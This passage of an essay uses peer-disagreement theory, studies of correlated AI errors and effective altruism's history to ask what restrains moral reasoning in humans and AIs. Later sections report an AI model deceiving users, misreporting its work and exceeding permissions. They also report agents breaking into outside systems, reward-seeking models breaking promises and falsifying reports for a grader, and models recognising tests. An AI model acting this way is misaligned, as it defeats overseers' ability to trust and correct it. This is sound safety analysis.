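People also choose their peers, and in moral matters they tend to choose people who already agree with them. Elga's example is Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. Ann thinks Beth is intelligent and honest but wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. She therefore expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too, and doesn't count her as a peer on that question. Elga uses the case to show that the equal weight view doesn't force people to suspend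 judgement on everything controversial. Choosing peers this way also means that the people whose disagreement someone would take most seriously are usually the least likely to disagree with them.

The same reasoning applies to a person's earlier self. Someone who rejects a theory they accepted years ago should give the old opinion a good deal of weight if they still agree with their former self about most related matters. Elga thinks they should heavily discount the old opinion if they have since had a religious conversion or come across an idea that reorganised their whole outlook. An AI reflecting alone can consult its earlier values if it keeps a record of them. By Elga's reasoning, it would give those values less weight as it moved away from them, so the check would be weakest when reflection had changed its values the most.

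### Why other people's arguments get a harder reading

Disagreement only shows that somebody has gone wrong. Finding the mistake means checking the arguments, and people are poor at checking their own. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with others. In their view, people make one-sided and often feeble arguments for what they already believe because they can rely on listeners to object if an argument isn't good enough, but they judge other people's arguments much more strictly.

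Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants solved short reasoning problems and gave an argument for each answer. They then assessed answers and arguments for the same problems that they thought were other people's, but one was their own. Among the participants who didn't notice, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected the argument they had given minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject it if their answer had been wrong, so they weren't simply being contrary.

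Groups do better than individuals on some reasoning problems. In a classic puzzle, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Which cards could prove the rule false? The answer is A and 7, but most people choose A and 4, or only A. When David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave students a version of this puzzle, about 9% of those working alone solved it, compared with about three-quarters of the groups.

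The puzzle has an answer that nearly everyone accepts once it is explained, so one person who sees it can persuade the rest. The question of how much a stranger's welfare counts has no such answer. Strict listeners can still expose a bad inference or a false factual claim when people discuss it, and much of effective altruism's reasoning consisted of inferences and factual claims. But they are less able to show a speaker that the starting values were wrong.

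### How many opinions a crowd is worth

Elga says that if 99 peers have independently reached a different answer, they should swamp one's own opinion. The word "independently" matters a great deal here. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, each person's error has variance σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The error in their average then has variance

σ²·(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

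For m fully independent people it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which is the effective number of opinions in the group. Twenty people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 20/4.8, or about 4.2 independent opinions. Ten thousand copies of an AI with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 10,000/8,000.2, or 1.25.

These correlations are only illustrations, but the formula has a ceiling of 1/ρ for any correlation above zero. Any number of people at 0.2 would therefore count as at most five opinions, and any number of copies at 0.8 as at most 1.25. A group gets close to its ceiling quickly. Ten copies at 0.8 already count as 1.22, so the other 9,990 add almost nothing.

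Votes have a similar limit. According to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), an infinitely large majority still errs with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where p is each voter's chance of being right, assumed to be above one half, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The ρ in this formula is the correlation between the underlying scores that determine the votes, which is not quite the same as the correlation between right and wrong answers. If each voter is right 90% of the time and ρ is 0.2, the majority errs only 0.2% of the time. At 0.8 it errs 7.6% of the time, hardly better than the 10% of a single voter.

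### How far AI models make the same mistakes

A correlation of 0.8 between copies is realistic for factual questions. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) drew up to 30 answers at a time from each of 13 openly available models, all small by current standards. Correlations between answers from the same model ranged from 0.53 to 0.97, so the ceilings ranged from 1.9 independent opinions down to 1.03. Part of this correlation arises because some questions are hard for a model on every attempt.

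On questions that call for a rough estimate, about 87% of the models' squared error came from biases shared by all of a model's answers, so averaging those answers reduced the error by only about 6%. On school mathematics problems, a single attempt was right 34.3% of the time and at least one of 30 attempts was right 54.4% of the time, but voting captured almost none of that difference. Accuracy rose much more when copies of a model read one another's answers and revised their own, by 26.5 percentage points with one other copy and 26.6 with 29. Much of this gain probably came from being able to reason while revising rather than from seeing other answers, because the first round had asked for an answer before any reasoning.

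Models from different companies are less alike than copies of one model, but they are far from independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 items, each asking how a pair of sentences was related. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

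Kohli also reports effective numbers of 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators on three datasets. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the answer key was the majority verdict of 100 annotators. If most annotators made the same mistake, it would count as the right answer, and a model that avoided it would be marked wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even after allowing for developer and other shared features. If that trend holds, the AIs best able to follow a difficult moral argument will also have the fewest real peers. Some of the overlap may have a simpler explanation, such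 as badly written questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists this as a possibility after finding shared errors between OpenAI and Anthropic models in an exploratory set of 46 questions.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders scored models less accurate than themselves too highly, especially those from the same company, because they marked wrong answers as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake. They therefore did not act as the strict listeners Mercier and Sperber describe. Human listeners share errors too, but participants in the 2016 experiments judged an argument more strictly merely because they believed it was someone else's. That belief would not help a grader that has the same misconception as the model it grades.

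A vote among models can produce a wrong answer even when one of them answers correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) found that models whose writing shares fewer patterns also tend to share fewer mistakes. Tieman and Markou estimated how many patterns pairs of models shared, out of 38 models, by testing how well a compression program could shrink their texts together. They then measured how often the same pairs made the same mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks. On a scale where zero is the agreement expected by chance, shared failure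 fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. Similarity in what the texts meant made almost no difference, with shared failure at 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least similar. So two models can express quite different opinions and still be liable to the same errors, and someone choosing critics for an AI should not go by their stated opinions alone.

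All of these studies used questions with an answer key. The correlations could be higher for reflection on values, since developers train their models towards similar ideas of good character. They could also be lower, since different reasoners may be less likely to reach the same answer to a moral question.

### When company makes reasoning worse

Like-minded peers can also make one another more extreme. After discussing an issue, they tend to hold a stronger version of the view they already leaned towards, an effect the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls group polarisation. David Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested this in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). They had 63 people from the Colorado cities of Boulder, which is liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is conservative, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups with others from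 their own city. The Boulder groups generally became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative.

Discussion can make a group overconfident because its members want each other's approval, but it can also do so when nobody cares about approval. Imagine six people who each know four arguments for a conclusion and one against, and no two of them know the same argument. Each argument for the conclusion doubles its odds, and each argument against halves them. Alone, each person puts the odds at 8 to 1. After a full discussion, everyone has heard 24 arguments for and six against, and the odds are 262,144 to 1. Those odds would be justified if the 30 arguments were a fair sample of all the arguments there are. But if the six met because they had all found the same conclusion appealing, they are badly overconfident, even though none of them has reasoned carelessly.

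Effective altruism had the conditions for polarisation, because its abstract ideas had attracted most members and their priorities varied with the groups they belonged to. Yet after years of shared discussion, the movement as a whole had not moved to one extreme. Members were still divided on longtermism and supported a mix of causes. If they were polarising, it seems to have happened within smaller groups.

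Copies of one AI would have fewer new arguments to share, since each could think of most of what the others could. They would also risk being swayed by repetition. If 1,000 copies all produce the same argument, a copy that counts each repetition as new support will become almost certain of a conclusion that only one argument supports.

Deference also makes a group look better informed than it is. No member of the movement could investigate moral philosophy, malaria and machine learning from scratch. Gregory Lewis's *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017), an essay on the movement's online forum, argues that people should usually trust the balance of expert opinion over their own view. But Carla Zoe Cremer's *Objections to Value-Alignment between Effective Altruists* (2020) argues that the movement prized agreement and intelligence and looked up to a small number of leaders, which made it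 harder for members to notice shared mistakes.

Suppose a movement has 1,000 members, and 800 of them, including one leader, hold that leader's opinion because it is the leader's. The other 200 think for themselves. In a simple average the leader's judgement has a weight of 0.8 and each independent member's has a weight of 0.001. The effective number of opinions is one divided by the sum of the squared weights,

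1/(0.8² + 200 × 0.001²),

or about 1.6. Nobody has lost any information. An observer who knew who had copied whom could count the leader once and have 201 opinions. Deference mostly does its damage when people forget that it is going on and take the 800 as confirmation. No survey appears to have established what the real proportions in effective altruism are.

Even a group of independent thinkers can act badly if any one of them can act for all. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe this in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists have accidentally created a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think it is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. What happens depends on the most optimistic person in the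 group, who is also the person most likely to have misjudged the benefits. If 20 people each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁰,

or about 64%.

The group could require a majority before anyone acts. With 20 independent people, the chance that 11 or more make the mistake is less than one in a billion. The only person who wants to act could also treat everyone else's restraint as evidence, as Christensen and Elga would advise, and hold back.

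Copies are less likely than independent peers to include one that wrongly acts, but a majority vote also helps them less. Suppose 20 copies each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to act, and the scores behind their decisions have a correlation of 0.8. The chance that at least one acts is only about 19%, because they tend to make the mistake together or not at all. With 10,000 copies, it rises to a little over half. A majority vote among infinitely many copies would still wrongly favor acting 3.3% of the time, compared with 5% for a single copy.

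### What would give an AI real peers

An AI might think it doesn't need peers. Christensen grants that a perfectly rational intellect certain of its own perfection would have no reason to defer to anyone, however many disagreed. No AI is in that position, but a very capable one might come close to believing it was. Elga defines a peer relative to one question at a time, so an AI that is far better than any human at mathematics may still be no better than a particular woman at saying what she would hate to lose.

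Other models are the easiest peers to supply. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), an earlier paper by Fortuna and Bertalanič, found that of the teams it examined, only those that mixed different models escaped a hard ceiling on their effective size. In their later experiments, a team of five different models made better rough estimates than any of its members, but mixed teams did not beat their strongest member on problems with a definite solution. When the question is about values, another AI may also have different goals, so it could honestly point out an error or invent one to steer the first AI towards those goals.

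Copies could be better peers if they knew different things. Suppose half the variance in a copy's error comes from its trained weights, 30% from the material it has read for the question, and 20% from chance. Copies that have all read the same material share 80% of the variance, so ρ is 0.8 and the ceiling is 1.25 opinions. If each copy reads different, independently chosen material, they share only the half that comes from the weights, and the ceiling rises to two. Varying the material can't raise it further, because the copies would still share any bias in how they read.

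Assigning roles probably achieves less. A copy told to attack a conclusion will search for objections it might otherwise have skipped. But Christensen points out that someone who has misjudged the evidence will very likely also misjudge how a sensible critic would see it. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that, among people, a dissenter who really disagreed prompted more original thinking than one playing devil's advocate.

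Human critics may be worth having even though they are slower than an AI and, on many questions, less reliable. Suppose a person joins the 10,000 copies, whose errors each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The person's errors are independent of theirs and have a variance of 4, so the typical error is twice as large as a copy's. If the AI weighs each source by its reliability, the person adds a quarter as much information as the first copy did, which is about as much as the other 9,999 copies added together. The real contribution would be smaller, because an AI trained on human writing will have picked up some human errors, but an AI trying to find the truth would still have a reason to ask people.

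Whether an AI should believe a human critic's reply depends on the question. Christensen lets people discount a friend's confidence that her child is the best violinist in the school, since parents tend to think so whatever the evidence. People have at least as strong an interest in an AI caring more about them, so it could discount their arguments that it should on the same grounds. It would have much less justification for discounting someone who says they don't want a kindness it has planned. That person is usually the best source on what they want, and an AI that puts even a billionth of its concern into people getting what they want has some reason to listen. Human critics could therefore probably do more to correct how an AI helps them than to change how much it cares.

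## What do public criticism and reputational cost do?

Suppose a charity plans to dig a well in a village. An engineer points out that the site floods every spring, a newspaper threatens to run a story that would scare off donors, and the villagers refuse to give up the land. Any of them might stop the well. The engineer would tell the charity something it had missed. The newspaper would deter the charity with the threat of lost donations, which would work just as well against a good plan. The charity would have to listen to the villagers because it needs their land.

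Public criticism can give people information, which helps only if they want the right answer. It also deters anyone with something to lose, though it can leave their beliefs unchanged. The people affected can push back too, depending on how much power they have, and they often know things that no outside critic does, such as whether they wanted a well. Effective altruists faced all three, as well as disagreement within the movement.

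### What critics taught the movement

Earning to give was the movement's most controversial early idea. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours answers the usual objections in *Earning to give*, its current page on the subject. These are that high-paying jobs can do harm, that taking one supports a bad economic system, and that people who get rich may stop wanting to give. But the organisation had become less enthusiastic about the idea years earlier, mostly for reasons other than these objections.

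80,000 Hours (2015) asked four of its team what share of altruistic graduates from good universities who were open to any career should earn to give in the long term. They answered 10%, 15%, 15% and 20%, and the organisation acknowledged that it had once put the share higher. Its reasons for lowering it were mostly new facts about money. Organisations in the movement were reporting that they lacked talented staff more than funds. Some earners could already pay several other people's salaries. Good Ventures, a foundation with billions of dollars, planned to spend most of its money over the next 30 to 40 years. None of these reasons came from people who found earning to give distasteful, and if funding had become scarce, the same reasoning would have favoured earning to give again.

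Public attention had more effect on how 80,000 Hours presented itself. Journalists loved earning to give because it was controversial, and at a 2014 conference many attendees thought the organisation existed mainly to promote it. In the 2015 post, 80,000 Hours regretted not steering journalists away from the subject. That correction went too far, and according to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, a post of this kind gave readers a much stronger message than staff had intended. When readers later greatly overestimated how much the organisation cared about AI, staff decided against a similar post because they feared another overreaction.

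Some of 80,000 Hours' early articles seemed to excuse taking a harmful job for its indirect benefits. In its review for 2014–15, the organisation rejected that view and regretted not correcting it sooner. It described the problem as a misconception among readers, so it is hard to tell whether anyone on the staff had changed their mind or only their wording.

Other critics did change what 80,000 Hours believed. When a reader pointed out that multi-level marketing was ethically dubious, staff took down a favourable interview about it within an hour. A more consequential correction came in 2019 from Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Cotra contacted people whose career changes 80,000 Hours had counted among its greatest successes, and some of them gave the organisation much less credit than it had given itself. Cotra estimated that it had overstated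 its effect on the careers it tracked by a factor of two. 80,000 Hours adopted a standard similar to Cotra's, and five of its top-rated successes no longer qualified. Cotra's criticism must have been hard to ignore, because Open Philanthropy was also one of the organisation's main funders.

The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, argued that GiveWell had overrated deworming (giving children tablets against parasitic worms) because it had not properly allowed for the benefits fading over time. GiveWell expected the criticism to lower its estimate of deworming's cost-effectiveness by 10% to 30%. It estimated that this would have influenced $2 million to $8 million of funding, and gave the institute $20,000. GiveWell still considered deworming in some places one of the most cost-effective programmes it knew of, though less certain than its top charities. Its highest earlier estimate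 was 38.3 times the value of handing out cash, and a 30% cut would reduce that to about 27.

In 2022 the movement paid for criticism more systematically, through a contest that drew 341 entries and awarded $120,000 to 31 of them. Alex Bates won $25,000 for two entries, one of which rebuilt GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model and criticised it for not analysing uncertainty. The judges admired the work but were not sure it should change which charities GiveWell recommended. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for reviewing an influential forecast of AI progress, and Lukas Gloor won the same amount for an essay on population ethics. Gloor argued that everyone owes others a minimum of decency and may largely decide for themselves what to aim for beyond it.

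Gloor questioned the movement's aims, while many of the other winners accepted them and criticised its methods. Michael Nielsen, who won $5,000, described a habit that shields those aims from criticism. In "EA judo", a member answers a sound objection by thanking the critic for showing how to do even more good. That is a fair reply to someone who has shown that a charity does less good than the movement thinks, but it doesn't answer a critic who doubts that people should try to do the most good.

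A list of prizes may also miss slow effects. One judge, who read 170 entries, thought that fundamental criticism works over about three years, through small shifts in what people notice, and that by the end they have forgotten the criticism that caused them. If so, critics influenced the movement's aims more than anyone can now trace.

### Maximisation and the collapse of FTX

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, criticised effective altruism's aims from inside the movement. He had once thought that critics should concentrate on the community, because its core idea of doing the most good possible was solid. In September 2022 he warned that maximisation is perilous. He argued that maximising one thing means giving up everything else for it, which is reckless for anyone who isn't sure they have picked the right thing. Effective altruists could neither agree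 on nor measure the good they were trying to maximise. He thought that most of them stayed out of trouble because they were moderate people who valued many things, and he didn't credit the movement's ideas for that moderation.

He warns about how an agent values things. An agent with diminishing returns for each of several values wastes a share of its resources if it is wrong about one of them, while a linear agent that is wrong about what is best may waste everything.

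Two months later FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed with billions of dollars of customers' money missing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the best-known person earning to give. In an interview that March, the economist Tyler Cowen had asked him about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing, with some caveats, to keep playing. After ten rounds the expected value is up by 22%, but the chance that anything is left is about one in 840. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. His answer to Cowen suggests why the prospect of ruin might not deter someone who reasons that way, though it doesn't explain the fraud.

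Before FTX collapsed, Sam Bankman-Fried's reputation mostly added to his influence. 80,000 Hours held him up as a model on its website and interviewed him on its podcast. Holden Karnofsky had some concerns about him, but Open Philanthropy had no formal relationship with FTX and Karnofsky did not think it was his responsibility to act on them. Karnofsky had also been growing less cautious, partly because people at FTX seemed to be succeeding without much caution, and partly, he later thought, because of peer pressure. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that former colleagues had warned several of the movement's leaders about Bankman-Fried years earlier. At least some of the information was therefore available, but nobody who had it managed to restrain him.

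FTX's customers could always have put pressure on Sam Bankman-Fried by withdrawing their money, but they didn't know they had a reason to. When doubts about the company's finances became public in November 2022, so many customers tried to withdraw at once that FTX failed within days. Their response was quick and effective, but it came too late for those who still had money there.

80,000 Hours then removed most of its references to Bankman-Fried and tightened its vetting. It now says that doing harm for the greater good is almost never right, and that people who think they are the exception are almost certainly wrong. This advice was hardly new, since 80,000 Hours had rejected harmful jobs seven years before the collapse. It also became more worried about people who set out to get extremely rich, because they may be tempted to act unethically to protect their fortunes. It tells them to find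 advisers who will stand up to them and to set up formal corporate governance.

Karnofsky also became more cautious about whom Open Philanthropy funded and associated with, and came to think the movement needed to work harder to identify bad actors. He wanted to write a detailed case against what he called hard-core utilitarianism, because he thought members would change their values in response to arguments rather than instructions from a leader.

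After the FTX crisis, ordinary members changed how they presented their involvement more than what they did. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, from December 2022, reports that the crisis had given around half of respondents concerns about the movement's central organisations, their leaders and the community's norms, but that satisfaction had fallen only a little. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* describes Rethink Priorities' follow-up survey of 398 people a year later. By then 31% had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas, and 15% had stopped promoting it for a time. Only 4.3% had stopped working on any of the movement's projects, and 2.5% had stopped donating to them.

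Those figures are probably too favourable, because people who had left in disgust were unlikely to fill in the survey. Among those who did, about 46% wanted the community to change more than it already had in response to the collapse, and 26% disagreed. It was still reasonable for them to keep donating. The fraud at a cryptocurrency exchange gave them reason to doubt some of their leaders, and perhaps maximisation, but it was no evidence that malaria nets had stopped working.

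### When reputation suppresses a correct view

Fear for their reputations also keeps people from sharing good conclusions. In about 1785 Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, wrote an essay arguing that the law should not punish sex between men, which was then punishable by death in England. He went through the harms that people attributed to it and found none that could justify the punishment. He wrote that if the worry was a lower birth rate, monks deserved to die even more cruelly. Bentham never published the essay, and it first appeared in print in 1978. England went on hanging men for the offence until 1835, three years after his death.

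Bentham reached the right answer but kept it to himself for fear of disgrace, so other people could neither build on his argument nor find its weak points. Effective altruists now have a similar reason to keep quiet, whether or not they are right, because much of what they say about insects or digital minds sounds absurd to most people and could damage their reputations.

How much this matters depends on how often unpopular conclusions are correct, and on what is at stake. Suppose a share q of them are correct. Acting on a correct one does an amount of good G, and acting on a mistaken one does an amount of harm H. A deterrent that stops people from acting on both equally often does more good than harm if

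(1 − q)·H > q·G.

If one unpopular conclusion in ten is correct, and a correct one does as much good as a mistaken one does harm, the deterrent prevents nine times as much harm as the good it blocks. If a correct one instead does twenty times as much good as a mistaken one does harm, the deterrent blocks more good than the harm it prevents. People in Bentham's time could not estimate these numbers, and people today may not be much better at it.

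It also matters whether people damage their reputations by arguing for a conclusion or by acting on it. Bentham's essay could have done little harm on paper, whereas Bankman-Fried harmed people by taking their money. A community that tolerates strange arguments and punishes dishonest conduct can keep most of the benefits of both tolerance and punishment. An AI indifferent to its reputation could publish an essay like Bentham's without suffering for it, but its indifference wouldn't make it more honest with its customers' money.

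### Can people get good care if they are powerless to object?

In the online debate on whether AIs would be kind, one argument is that pushback was central to how people learned to care for one another. Caring well takes skill as well as goodwill. A medieval person with unlimited power would probably have made their loved ones miserable, because people then lacked today's understanding of psychology and morality. Humanity gained that understanding over many generations, as victims of clumsy care resisted and scientists and philosophers learned from their complaints. Recipients also often had enough power to make carers go along with their wishes.

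On this view, no known way of training an AI gives humans as much influence over its values as people have had over one another's. The AI would therefore care about humans the way people care about animals or cultures, keeping the features it liked and redesigning the rest.

Effective altruists have often helped recipients who could not challenge their decisions. A family can leave a mosquito net in its packaging, but it cannot take back the donor's money and spend it on something else. GiveWell funded a survey, published in 2019, that asked people in poor parts of Ghana and Kenya how they valued saving lives compared with extra income, but the respondents had no power over what GiveWell did next. Hens can't object when a campaign misjudges what they want, and neither can people who will be born in the next millennium. As the movement extended its concern to animals and future people, it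 took on more recipients who depended entirely on others to speak for them.

Christiano addressed a related argument that kindness comes mainly from moral norms that cultures built up over time, and that AIs will have nothing similar. He replied that this kindness evidently extends to beings who took no part in building those norms. Effective altruism is an example, since some effective altruists give up a good deal of money to help hens. Christiano concludes that predicting a strong difference between humans and AIs requires more detailed guesses about their minds and cultures.

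Christiano's reply is stronger evidence that care can spread than that it stays good as it spreads. People love dogs, but breeders who love pugs have given them faces so flat that many struggle to breathe, and the dogs had no way to refuse. In the terms used earlier, his point is about the object of care and perhaps its weight, while the argument from pushback is mostly about whether the carer understands what the recipient wants.

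An AI has one advantage over a medieval person, which is that its training data include many complaints about misguided care. Among them are memoirs by people who grew up in harsh orphanages, writings by disability activists who objected to other people deciding for them, and many letters to advice columnists about overbearing parents. So the AI may have learned very well how care goes wrong without anyone having to resist it in person. These complaints provide the information that pushback carries, but they don't replace a recipient's power to say no. That power matters most in cases the old complaints don't cover, and an AI that could remake human lives would meet many of those.

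### The pressure on today's AIs

AIs currently face plenty of outside pressure. Developers train them on human ratings and automated scores, users complain or switch to a rival, and companies test new models before release. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, from September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Astra had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of whether a system follows human intent. It deceived users more than its predecessor had, sometimes misreporting what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

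The pressures on a model can conflict. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between staying within a task's scope and avoiding "laziness", which means giving up when the task gets difficult. Astra had improved on laziness. A user who wants the job finished and a safety tester who wants the model to ask first may be pulling it in opposite directions, as donors and critics sometimes do with a charity.

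Withholding a release also does nothing about models the developer never meant to release. Earlier that summer, hundreds of agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Australian government and the United Nations later found that OpenAI's agents had gained access to their websites by similar but less extensive methods. Mint reports that many of the publicly known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to launch. The company responded with a new monitoring system and stricter rules for its engineers.

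These pressures differ from those on a human reputation because the developer bears the loss, not the model. Bankman-Fried lost his own fortune and freedom. When OpenAI shelved Astra, the company took the loss and the model learned nothing from the decision, though OpenAI can train Astra's successors differently. In this respect the tests resemble selective breeding more than a threat. They can work as a threat on a model that knows about them and cares about the results, but such a model has a reason to behave well in tests whatever its values are.

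### Approval as a goal

A model that pursues its developers' goals and a model that pursues a high score will behave alike as long as the score rewards those goals. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They changed what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its work, and watched whether its behaviour changed to match.

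To do this they generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, set in a world where the grader prefers one style of computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If each copy writes in the style it believes the grader likes, the model is following the grader's preference over the leadership's. They used documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might have recognised that as a test. They had also tried documents about only one party's preference, but these didn't work because a model would assume that the other party wanted the same thing.

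Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from four stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, the company's leadership and European law. The versions differed much less when the documents set any two of those other parties against each other, so the later ones had not just become more responsive to whatever they had read. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

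The researchers then tried the same thing with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. They measured how often it broke the promise:

| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
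| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late version. The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty was to its advantage, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. A tester who saw only the 9% would have concluded that training had made the model more trustworthy. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second test, in which the model could get ahead by falsifying a report to regulators.

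In one sense the training did shape what the model cared about, but it led the model to put great weight on the grader's opinion, which wasn't what the developers hoped for. More training of the same kind may not fix this, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards gets the same high score as one that shares the developers' aims. These versions had no safety training, so they don't show how the finished o3 would behave, but they do show that a model can respond to outside pressure by becoming very good at working out what the pressure is for.

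Effective altruists who stopped saying "EA" after FTX had also noticed what their audience wanted to hear. But they mostly kept donating while the movement was unpopular with the public, so their giving can't have depended much on public approval. It may have depended on the approval of other effective altruists, which the survey doesn't test.

### When nobody's approval matters

The study's definition of reward-seeking covers two kinds of model, neither of which gives humans much protection. They would behave differently if graders lost their power. A model that seeks approval only as a means, perhaps to avoid having its values changed, would have no reason to keep pleasing graders who could no longer help or hinder its goals. A model that seeks approval for its own sake would still seek it, but might take control of the grader to be sure of getting it.

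The general problem is easy to state as a sum. Suppose an AI could gain g by doing something that harms humans. There is a probability p that others would find out and respond, which would cost it L. It also cares about the harm, H, with a weight of w. It holds back if

p·L + w·H > g.

Suppose the gain is 10, the chance of a response is 20% and the loss would be 100. The AI holds back even if it doesn't care about humans at all, because the expected loss of 20 is more than the gain. Now suppose it no longer depends on anyone, so L is zero. If w is one billionth, it holds back only when the harm is more than ten billion. Weak care that looked adequate while people could still switch the AI off would then restrain it only where behaving well meant giving up very little. Sparing humanity's existence might be one of those cases, as Christiano's estimates suggest, but keeping promises to individual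 people often would not be.

Some deterrence could outlast the AI's dependence on humans if the AI wasn't sure that the dependence had ended. An AI that saw a one-in-a-thousand chance that it was in a test, and stood to lose a million units of value if it failed, would count that as an expected loss of 1,000 units. But this works only while the AI can't tell tests from reality, and current models sometimes can. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that identified a conflict between the grader's wishes and someone else's as a test, and chose the answer they thought the testers were looking for.

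People also behave decently when they are sure that nobody will find out, because they have come to care about the rules that others once enforced. Training might produce this disposition in an AI, and it would last even if every outside check were removed. But good behaviour under supervision is poor evidence that an AI has it.

Other AIs could take over from humans in deterring an AI from harming people, if they noticed the harm and were strong enough to punish it. An AI that needs trading partners or allies has a reputation to protect, but it is unclear whether harming humans would damage it. Other AIs might be wary of a partner that had turned on a weaker party, since any of them could become the weaker party later, but human experience gives only limited support for this. Someone who tortures a dog loses friends and customers because enough other people care about dogs, but few people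 refuse to do business with someone who eats beef, even though the cow was also the weaker party.

So AIs would probably punish the mistreatment of humans only if a good number of them already cared about humans, or depended on others that did. Those AIs could then pressure an indifferent AI into behaving better than its own values would lead it to. Copies of the indifferent AI would add little pressure, because they would share its indifference. If all the AIs cared only weakly, each might also leave the burden of intervening to the others, as Karnofsky left it to others to act on his concerns about Bankman-Fried.

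## Do limited time and attention hold moral reasoning back?

Critics, customers and rivals restrain people, and so do tiredness, distraction and divided loyalties, though usually without anyone intending it. Someone may read Singer's essay on famine, find no fault in it, and still go to work the next day as before.

Many people stop before an argument's last step. Suppose a woman accepts that an animal's suffering matters as much as similar suffering in a human. Wild animals vastly outnumber farmed ones, and most of them die soon after birth or hatching, often painfully. So wild nature may contain far more suffering than happiness, and it might be better if there were less wild nature. She will probably reject that conclusion, even if she can't say which step was wrong. Ajeya Cotra, who checked 80,000 Hours' success stories, has compared this kind of reasoning to a train to crazy town, which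 people leave at different stops. *#152* (Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris, 2023), an interview with Carlsmith, has a section on the "crazy train", followed by discussion of whether we are living in a simulation and whether decisions can affect the past. Getting off is often sensible, because a bizarre conclusion is some evidence of an undetected mistake.

Some people hold all the premises of a moral argument but never put them together. A person with 1,000 moral and factual beliefs has 499,500 pairs to compare, which would take about four years of full-time work at one minute per pair. At the same speed, 10,000 AI agents could divide the pairs among themselves and finish in under an hour.

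Even someone who follows a moral argument to its conclusion has other commitments, such as a mortgage, family and hobbies, that also take money and time. If all of a person's attachments have diminishing returns, like the first toy agent's aims, no argument will lead them to give all their money and time to strangers.

### What ethics professors eat and give

If thinking hard about morality were enough to change how people live, professional ethicists should live differently from their colleagues. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) tested this in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* by surveying professors at universities in five US states. They received responses from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments, a response rate of 58%. The survey first asked respondents what was right and wrong, then what they did themselves.

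| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating mammals as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
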